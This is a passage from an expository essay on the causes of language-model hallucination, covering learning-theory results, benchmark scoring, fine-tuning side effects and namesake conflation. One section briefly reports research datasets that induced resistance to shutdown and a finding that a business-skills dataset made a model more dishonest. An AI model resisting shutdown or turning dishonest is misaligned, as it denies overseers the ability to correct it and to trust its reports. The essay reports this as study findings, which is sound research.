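The sorting argument also covers errors that occur even when the training data are complete. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give it the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model has the same input for each and can't favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. If the two prompts are equally common, any trigram model is wrong at least half the time.

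This is much closer to an error of combining true statements. Both complete sentences can be in the training data, and the model joins parts of the two because it no longer has access to the word that distinguishes them. But a model that can look further back can avoid this mistake, so under the theorem the error is unavoidable only for learners too limited to represent the distinction.

### Saying "I don't know"

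A learner that answers "I don't know" to every question never makes an error. A more useful learner answers the questions that its true training data settled and declines the rest. This second learner is poorly calibrated to the text, but that isn't a defect in an assistant. OpenAI argues in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Adding abstentions to the training text isn't enough, however, because a calibrated model would still answer unfamiliar questions about as often as the text does.

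Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training partly because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right has a better expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses *L* points instead, a guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Only one of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even that one might score such an admission below an answer with factual errors.

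They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt explained that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and beat o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

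Kalai and colleagues also tested a precaution on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% correct, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern. A useful precaution can therefore lower a model's accuracy score. The experiment can't show whether developers have rejected such precautions for this reason.

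*AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions in six domains from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

These rates differ widely. On a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. Those figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The gap between the models is too wide to treat guessing as an unavoidable result of learning from text,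 and MiniCPM5-1B's result shows that a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

### Learning to make only true statements

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether a learner can eventually stop making errors. In their game, an adversary secretly picks a "language" from a list of candidates. Each candidate can be any infinite set of statements, and we can think of it as the set of truths in one possible world. The adversary then presents the language's statements one by one, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each one, the learner must produce a statement from the language that it hasn't yet seen. Nobody tells the learner whether it succeeded. It wins if, from some point on, all its statements are new and true.

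Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm wins for every countable list, meaning any list, finite or infinite, whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls this surprising because Gold and Angluin had proved that learners usually can't identify the language the adversary picked.

An example from a later paper uses integers instead of statements. Suppose the language contains either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward. A learner that has seen 7 and 12 can safely answer 13, since every candidate that contains 12 also contains 13. It can continue like this forever without learning where the language starts. For harder lists of candidate languages, the algorithm uses provisional candidates that fit the examples so far and refines them as more arrive.

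This shows that a learner can eventually stop making false statements. The winning algorithm may still make them early on, while its provisional candidate is too broad. For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the learner can always be right after a certain number of examples, which is fixed in advance. A learner that stayed silent until then would never make a false statement. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that for infinite lists, the time of the last error can depend on the language and on the order of the examples. The learner doesn't know the language, so in general it can't tell when it has become reliable.

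### The cost of covering everything

The learner in the integer example is always right, but it never mentions a number smaller than those it has seen. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study whether a learner given random examples from a language can be both consistent and broad. A learner has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen member of the language approaches 1 as examples accumulate. It is consistent if the probability that it can produce anything false or already seen approaches zero as examples accumulate. They prove that for most lists of languages, no learner from a large class, which includes models that predict the next word, can have both properties.

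Suppose a learner sees integers from an unknown language, and the smallest so far is −5. If the language contains only the integers from −5 up, a learner that might say −6 can produce a falsehood, but if it contains all the integers, a learner that would never say −6 lacks breadth. No finite set of examples can settle the question, because any such set fits both the language of all integers and one that starts at the set's smallest number. More generally, a learner whose possible statements exactly matched the unseen truths would in effect have identified the language, which Gold and Angluin showed is usually impossible.

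Breadth is a strong requirement, since a useful model doesn't need to be able to state every truth. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list if the learner also sees false statements labeled as false. They suggest that feedback after next-word training could supply such examples. So these errors, too, come from missing information, here about what is false.

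### Two classes that no learner can cover together

Learning theory also has a result about combining learners rather than sources. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, construct two classes of languages, each with a learner that succeeds on it, and prove that no learner succeeds on the two classes combined.

Languages in the "negative" class lack finitely many negative integers but infinitely many positive ones. A learner can win by answering −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping numbers it has already seen, because it eventually gets past all the missing ones. In the "positive" class the signs are reversed, so a learner can win by counting upward.

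Now suppose a learner tries to cover both classes. The adversary lists −1, −2, −3 and so on until the learner answers with a negative integer not yet on the list. The adversary then leaves a gap above every positive integer either player has used and lists positive integers from there until the learner answers with one not yet on the list. The adversary never lists that integer. It returns to the negative integers where it left off, and the cycle repeats.

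If the learner ever stops following these switches, the adversary stays on the same side forever. The adversary's numbers then form a language from one of the two classes, and every later answer from the learner is false or a repetition. If the learner always follows, the adversary eventually lists every negative integer and infinitely many positive ones, with infinitely many gaps. These numbers form a language from the negative class, and the learner has given a false answer in every cycle.

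The theorem doesn't assume calibration or breadth, and it holds however much computing power the learner has. But it requires the learner to keep answering, so a learner that may stay silent can avoid the errors. At least one of the classes must also be uncountable, meaning its languages can't all be put in a numbered list. If both were countable, we could merge them into one such list, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm would succeed.

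Hanneke and colleagues conclude that we can't always combine two successful learners into a more powerful one. The errors arise because the learner never determines which class the target language belongs to. They don't come from joining statements from different sources, since all the examples describe that one language.

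## A programming language inferred from a city: associations learned in fine-tuning

A model taught that Raul lives in Paris may infer that he speaks French, as other Parisians do. It may also infer that he programs in Java, if the other Parisians in its training text do. Huang and colleagues attribute both inferences to out-of-context reasoning, drawing a conclusion from facts that the model learned in training and that are not in the prompt. A mistake about Raul's programming, unlike an invented lunch or birthday, comes directly from combining statements that may all be true.

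### A hundred invented people

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people for their experiment and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact and a second trait, which the researchers call the implication. In one version, the fact was a country of birth and the implication was a programming language, so the training text included "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". The text gave the fact for all 100 people but the implication for only four in each group. The researchers then tested whether the model extended the implication to the other 16.

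They fine-tuned five openly available models on five such links. One matched Tokyo, Paris, Beijing, Mumbai and Berlin with the languages people really speak there, such as Japanese in Tokyo and French in Paris. Another scrambled the same cities and languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked color, and sport to music.

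For each test question, the researchers ranked all ten possible answers (five facts and five implications) by the probability the model gave them, with the most probable answer ranked 0. The table shows the average rank of the answer that fits the person's group.

| Model | City, language (real) | City, language (scrambled) | Country, programming | Profession, color | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
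| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that knew the answer was a programming language but guessed which of the five would average 2, and one that guessed among all ten answers would average 4.5.

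The results for the real link were nearly perfect, at most 0.13. But the models already knew from pretraining that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so this is weak evidence of how easily they learn a new link. The 20 results for the invented links ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Half are below 1, and some are very strong. Each miss counts as at least 1, so OLMo's 0.15 means that it ranked the fitting programming language first for at least 85% of the people. But three results are worse than guessing among the five implications, and two of the results for colors are only slightly better than guessing.

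The table probably shows how strong the effect can get rather than its usual strength, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates, which control the size of each change to the weights, and reported the one with the lowest average rank on the test questions.

They also repeated the experiment with 500 real people from a set of trivia questions, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. The models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, while guessing among the sports would average 4.5. However, the random pairing probably made most of the training statements false, so this version is weaker evidence about what a model does with true ones. Llama's results also appear to contain a misprint, because three runs averaging 2.29 cannot produce the reported standard error of 4.26.

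### Why training favors the inference

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analyze a transformer with a single attention layer. It receives a name and a relation, such as "Raul" and "codes in", and scores every possible answer. We can picture its weights as a table with a row for each answer and a column for each name and each relation. An answer's score is the sum of its entries in the name's column and the relation's column.

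An actual transformer stores this table as the product of two matrices, called the output and value matrices. Theorists often replace the two with one combined matrix to simplify the mathematics. Both versions can represent the same tables if the two matrices are large enough.

Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 20 groups of four names, giving the implication for only one name in each group. Both learned the training statements perfectly. The version with separate matrices also gave the linked answer for the other three names, while the combined version did no better than guessing.

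The difference comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which makes many small changes to the weights. Once a network answers every training question correctly, gradient descent can still reduce the penalty by making all the weights larger. This makes the network more confident by widening the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong one's. The weights therefore keep growing, but their proportions tend to settle toward those that achieve a given margin with the smallest weights.

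The measure of size depends on the version. With a combined matrix, size is the sum of the squares of the table's entries, so any entry that the training statements don't constrain shrinks to zero, including those for implications the network never saw. With separate matrices, size is the sum of the squares of the entries in both matrices. For a given table, half the smallest possible value of that sum is the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These are the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the table, so the norm is low when many columns repeat a few patterns.

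A simplified table shows the effect. Suppose two people share a fact, and the training text gives the implication for only one of them. If training sets three of the entries to 1, one entry, *t*, is left free:

| | Person with known implication | Person with unknown implication |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 1 | 1 |
| Implication | 1 | *t* |

The sum of squares is 3 + *t*², which is smallest when *t* is 0. The nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − *t*)²) for *t* between 0 and 1, which is smallest when *t* is 1. When *t* is 1, the second column equals the first, and the network also assigns the implication to the second person.

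Copying the column in full isn't always the cheapest solution. If three people in the group have unknown implications, the square of the nuclear norm becomes 5 + 3*t*² + 2√3(1 − *t*), which is smallest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 0.58. This matches the general theorem. If the margin on the training statements is at least 1, then the margin on an implication the network never saw is at least

min(√(*m*_train/*m*_test), 1)

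*m*_train is the number of people in each group whose implication is in the training text, and *m*_test is the number whose implication is left out. In the one-layer experiment, these numbers were 1 and 3, which gives √(1/3), or 0.58. For the language models they were 4 and 16, for which the formula gives 0.5. With a combined matrix, the margin between the linked implication and any other is exactly zero.

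The margin of 0.58 grows with the weights. When the margin on the training statements reaches 20, the margin on the unseen implications is at least 11.5, which makes the linked answer roughly 100,000 times as probable as any other.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the fact causes the implication. The theorem treats names, facts and implications as arbitrary symbols, so replacing "speaks French" with "codes in Java" doesn't change the result. It also doesn't account for the amount of evidence. One example in a group of four gives a higher bound than four examples in a group of 20, although four people who agree are better evidence of a rule than one person. Even with one example for every 100 unknown cases, the bound is 0.1, so the linked answer still ranks first.

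The proof for separate matrices assumes that the network's attention is fixed and that training has run long enough for the proportions to settle. It also leaves out what a model learned before fine-tuning, which is a serious gap. All the language models were trained with the same ratio of known to unknown implications, yet their results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

### A rule without exceptions

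In Huang and colleagues' training text, the invented links have no exceptions. For example, every person born in Brazil whose programming language appears in the text codes in Assembly. If the languages were random, the chance that all four people would match in each of the five groups would be about 1 in 30 billion. A human reader would also suspect a rule, and would be right, because the researchers used one to write the text. Huang and colleagues call the model's answers hallucinations when it applies these links to the other 80 invented people, but those answers match the researchers' answer key, which is the only truth about those people.

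The inference is ordinary induction, and its conclusion is false only when a new case differs from the examples. Suppose the first four Brazilians at a company code in Assembly because they all maintain the same old machine, and a fifth joins another department and codes in Python. The company's website describes the first four accurately, but a model trained on it may generate the false claim that the fifth codes in Assembly, which appears in no source. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) still question the assumption that a model should never go beyond what its training text states or entails, because such inferences are part of what makes it useful.

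Exceptions in the training text are the most obvious evidence that a link is a coincidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested links with a controlled number of exceptions. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with a chosen probability, and otherwise the attribute was random. The training text contained no errors about anyone.

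The researchers also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The stronger the link between surname and attribute, the less often the models gave this answer, and the less accurately they recalled facts about the people they had been trained on. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty inside a model also became much worse at detecting its mistakes, because the model was confident in them.

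These guesses are reasonable. If surnames determine attributes 90% of the time and strangers follow the same pattern, a guess from the surname will be right about 90% of the time. A learner that sees a few exceptions can infer that the link is imperfect, but guessing from the surname still usually works, and the learner will be confidently wrong about the people who don't fit the pattern.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in deployed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The models were more confident and more consistent in their answers when the people and things in the question often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer. This overlap is only a rough measure of misleading association, since it also tends to be high for correct answers. But in two open models, most methods for detecting wrong answers did barely better than chance where the overlap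 was greatest.

Training text could also help a model separate causes from coincidences by describing people whose circumstances change. If Raul moves from Paris to Berlin, he will probably learn German, but he has no reason to stop using Java. A model trained on many such examples could learn that a city affects the languages people speak but not the ones they program in. An explanation, such as a sentence about the old machine, would also help. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained their models on such text.

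### What pretraining contributes

A model can use a new fact in an inference only if fine-tuning stores the fact where the rest of the network can access it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose that models learn to do this in pretraining, whenever they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. For example, a model that has learned where someone lives may then be trained on text that states which language that person speaks. It could memorize the language as a separate fact, but it could also learn to infer the language from the stored city, which would work for people it learns about later.

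This hypothesis predicts that the order of the training text matters. To test it, Feng and colleagues gave each city a random animal and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained models on both kinds of sentence for one set of people, then on only the "dax" sentences for new people. The models inferred the new people's animals much better if the "dax" sentences had come before the "wug" sentences in the first stage, or if the two had been mixed together. If the "wug" sentences had come first, the models still learned all the sentences but drew far fewer of the inferences. They did draw a few, so another mechanism probably contributes.

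The researchers also moved the route from one model to another. They recorded how one model's weights changed as it learned the implications, then added this change to a second model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animal matching each person's new city improved from 9.1 to 1.1, compared with 8.4 for a control. The first model had therefore learned a general route from cities to animals as well as some individual pairings.

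Mehri and Schütze's study is the closest follow-up to Huang and colleagues' experiment, and it helps explain why some links spread more easily than others. Mehri and Schütze took 70 relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced the answers with random words, usually animals. For example, when "crab" replaced "Europe", they taught the model that the crab was the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel, then asked about Munich. The text never mentioned continents, so the model had to supply the fact that both cities are in Europe.

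In all eleven models, the best predictor of success on new places was how well a linear formula could read the original answer from the model's internal representation of the place before fine-tuning. Across relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to state the continent when asked. A model may therefore be able to state a fact without being able to generalize from it. The formula also predicted some of the mistakes. Its three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers.

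An accidental link should therefore spread most easily among things that a model already groups together. If every European city in a text happens to have a tram, for instance, a model may infer that other European cities have trams too. It may be less likely to generalize this way if the cities with trams have only their six-letter names in common.

### From bird names to a 19th-century persona

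Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts can also change a model's answers on subjects that the facts don't mention. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to give 19th-century names for birds. The models then behaved more generally as if they were living in the 19th century (recounted in Terry, 2026, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*).

The old names are not false, but they appear without a date, like the newspaper's sentence about President Hoover. The model in effect supplies one, and its guess is sensible because the people who used these names mostly lived in the 19th century. But a modern historian of ornithology could have written the same list. If the model then gives a 19th-century year as the current year, its answer is a false claim that appears in none of the sources.

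When a model averages its sources, each new word shifts the weight it gives them. Fine-tuning on old bird names may similarly shift weight toward 19th-century writers, but this shift would last from one conversation to the next.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such cases. They chose eight behaviors, including a 19th-century persona, signs of distress and resistance to being shut down. Their software found 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that each produced one of these behaviors in a small model. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

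The effects usually carried over to other models. Of all the sets, 72% had the intended effect in each of five other models, and the figure was 85% for the 19th-century persona. The effects were also hard for researchers to predict. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed each set's effect from a list, they were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets had several effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%.

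The collection doesn't show how often ordinary training text has such effects, because the software was searching for them. Many of the effects are small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the model again on the same data, as also happened to Betley and colleagues. But such effects also occur outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

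Terry tested a more specific prediction, that a model trained to favor Southern sports teams might also become more conservative, because the South of the United States tends to vote more conservatively than the coasts. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model on 99 answers naming a Southern team as its favorite, and another on 98 answers naming a coastal team. Both copies then rated their support for nine political causes and institutions from 0 to 9.

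The two copies' views changed, but not in the expected directions. They usually gave similar ratings, and both moved toward gun rights and abortion rights. Sometimes they rated gay marriage 1, while the original model almost always rated it 9. When Terry asked for an explanation, some replies gave reasons for the low rating, one gave 9 as the correct rating, and others were gibberish.

Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the model to express opinions or made it less coherent. Either explanation would account for the similarity between the two copies. The link between region and politics is real and familiar, unlike the link between Brazil and Assembly, but the model didn't follow it. This was only one model and one training setup, but it shows that a model won't necessarily infer one thing from another just because the two are strongly associated in the world.

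### Limiting the spread

Training a network with one combined matrix would prevent the inference about Java, at least in the one-layer model, but also the inference about French. Feng and colleagues got a similar result in a full-sized model by freezing its first 24 layers during fine-tuning, so only the later layers could change. The model still learned where each person lived, but the average rank of the right language worsened from 0.0 to 6.5.

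A more selective method may work for broad changes in behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models on unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rates for medicine and for another subject fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted five different models. Common ways to restrain training, such as penalizing large weights, mostly moved a model along this line, reducing the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects by weakening what the model learned about medicine.

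Changing only the last three layers lowered the slope of the line. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers changed. A model could therefore learn the medical behavior well and show less of it elsewhere. This didn't work for flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers changed. The training examples were deliberately bad advice, so the study doesn't show that the method would stop a false inference from true facts.

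How widely a lesson spreads also depends on the setting in which the model learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a model learned new behaviors while playing a character, such as a competitor or a playful mentor. In all nine cases tested, the behaviors spread more widely when the researchers had first trained the character to respond more like the model's usual self. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* therefore suggests teaching a lesson that should stay narrow in a setting unlike the model's normal one.

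Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe a different side effect, in which learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. After a model learned that a made-up city, Bergadena, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", learning even a million new facts did almost no damage. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere mainly with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

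Kaplan and colleagues' remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by about 15 percentage points. With self-distillation, the drop was about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. This protects existing knowledge, but the model has no earlier knowledge of Raul's programming to protect. The penalty also applies only to the training examples, which don't include the question of what Raul codes in. They didn't test whether self-distillation prevents invented links.

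Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that any learner could avoid these errors without losing some ability to generalize. They study kernel methods, which predict outcomes for new cases from their similarity to old ones, and prove in a simplified setting that kernel methods must rely on misleading correlations to generalize well. A kernel method that counts only nearly identical cases as similar can memorize all its training data, and its wrong answers are easy to detect, but it can predict almost nothing about cases it hasn't seen.

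## True sentences joined into a false account: namesakes and news posts

Chatbots and search engines often retrieve relevant pages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. With the facts in the prompt, the model has less need for associations from its training, such as the link between a city and a programming language, but it can still combine the retrieved facts into a false account.

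### Two men called Dick Hanley

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested this with people who share a name. They picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, software retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and a model had to write a biography using only them.

Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a football coach. Wikipedia supports both statements, but a reader will assume that they describe one man, who died in his thirties. The mixed biography of Anna Blanc has the same kind of error, but here the model still had the context it needed, because the prompt included the passages' titles, with labels such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

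The usual way of checking long answers doesn't detect this error. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The Hanley biography scores 100% because FActScore doesn't account for whose biography a claim comes from. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" counts as supported because it is true of the coach. Checking the citations doesn't help either, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

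Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks every claim in the group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches the group. One biography of John Hemming combined an explorer born in Vancouver with two namesakes, one who went to Clapham Grammar School and one who studied physics at Oxford. Its score fell from 100% to 71% under the revised measure. That still seems high for a biography of a man who never existed, but D-FActScore counts every claim that fits the explorer as correct.

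Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each biography appeared to describe and how many its facts were actually about.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People it appears to describe | People its facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
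| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The revised measure reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made each claim accurate, but it was worse at keeping the namesakes apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. A larger model didn't help much. When Chiang and Lee automatically evaluated biographies for all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 86.4% and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%. The larger version mentioned more of the namesakes but still failed to separate them properly.

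These models are old, but software built on newer ones still confuses namesakes. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's knowledge into a database. The system recorded that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. This is true of the duke's mother, who died in 1550, but the system attached the fact to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married a Holy Roman Emperor in 1622.

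A similar mistake led to a court case in Germany. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* that people searched for why a local doctor had left his post as chief physician. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in prose, responded with a serious criminal allegation. The facts behind the answer were true but were about a different man. In September 2026 the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer.

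Software can avoid such mistakes by treating two mentions of a name as different people unless they closely match. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building databases from language models, has a setting for this, but that setting produces more duplicate entries. If one entry gives a woman's birthplace and a duplicate gives her profession, the database can't combine the two facts, so it misses true conclusions that depend on both.

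Joining claims is much less risky when they all concern one person. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), language models broke biographies into separate claims and then rewrote the claims as prose. The rewritten biographies were about 93% to 94% accurate. The researchers examined 20 of the faulty samples and traced only 5 to the joining step.

### A common fact displaces a rare one

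Fame had little effect on which namesake the models chose. When a model wrote about only one of the namesakes in the passages, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page 45% to 55% of the time, about the same as choosing randomly between two people. How often a fact appears in the training data matters much more when a model answers from memory.

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. OLMo's training text mentions male AI scientists more often than female ones, and the model answered as if the word "female" weren't in the question. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

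Overshadowing can blend two true statements that share most of their words. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with the phrases "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first is far more common, a model that underweights "Groundhog" may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Similarly, if asked about a famous singer in North Korea, a model that underweights "singer" may answer "Kim Jong Un".

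To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the dates of fictional events. For each example with a rare answer, the training text contained 10 to 100 examples with a common one. They counted how often a model gave the common answer where the rare one was correct, then divided this by how often it gave the common answer correctly. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio rose from 46% to 71% for dates and from 51% to 74% for places as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. The models made these mistakes even though the rare facts were in their training text.

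In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random sequences of words, which allowed them to vary three quantities separately:

- *P*, the relative popularity, is the number of common examples for each rare one.
- *L*, the relative length, is the length of the question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" distinguishes it, so *L* is 7.
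- *S* is the size of the model.

The error rate *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the formula is

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

where *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The line can't continue forever, and in the 2024 experiments with random sequences, Llama-2-7B had already reached an error rate of 100% at 100:1. Within the range tested, though, the formula worked well. Fitted only to random sequences, it predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average error of 8%, which is like predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

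The length effect may explain a mistake by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. Zhang and colleagues put a dead cat in the box and asked how likely it was to be alive. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% when the question was short, but 50% when a longer version described the rest of the apparatus.

The evidence that larger models make more of these errors is weaker. In the 2024 experiments with random sequences, the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 160 million weights, had an average error rate of 77.3%, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, had 82.1%. The three in between were close to 78.5%. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest model did worse than the largest. The 2025 study included models with up to 13 billion weights, but they came from several families, which may differ in more than size.

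Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no further training. Their method hides parts of the question one at a time and checks how the model's probabilities change. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, Qwen-Chat named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. If hiding the word "African" hardly changes the probabilities, the model is probably ignoring it. The method then favors answers that become more likely when the word is present.

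Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 40% with "African" in the question and 50% without it, and gives a researcher who is African 5% with the word and 1% without it. The method picks the African researcher because adding "African" multiplies that researcher's probability by 5 and Bengio's by only 0.8. To avoid picking very improbable words, the method considers only those with at least 1% of the most probable word's probability.

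This raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on dates from 41% to 65%. It also raised accuracy from 9% to 27% in cases where a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had memorized. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help with dates, where accuracy was 40%.

Recent studies suggest that larger models remember more but may also rely more on what they remember. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Models gave real references more often when they were larger and when the topic had a larger literature. These two factors explained 60% of the variation among the 16 models in the main analysis. However, each model could choose which references to give. A question about a particular rare fact is a harder test, because a model may know that fact and still answer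 with a common one.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) studies what happens when the prompt contradicts a model's memory. For example, Argentina's men were football's world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final needs the new champions to be given in the prompt. Across 31 models, larger ones tended to choose the memorized answer more often, especially about frequently mentioned subjects. The size of the effect varied a lot between model families, and rewording the question could change the result substantially.

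Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a variation on a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly answered that their number wouldn't change. A reasoning model reasoned that the infertility must be temporary and gave the growing numbers from the classic solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains similar puzzles, but the people who wrote them were told to check that large models still got them wrong. The puzzles therefore show that the error was possible in mid-2025, but not how common it was then or is now.

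### True events in the wrong order

An account can also be false even when it doesn't mix up any people or conditions. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. The revised measure doesn't check whether one fact explains another.

The order of the sentences can imply such a link without the word "because". Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who left her violent partner, Mike, and later went out with John. If a summary mentions the outing before the violence, readers may think the outing provoked it.

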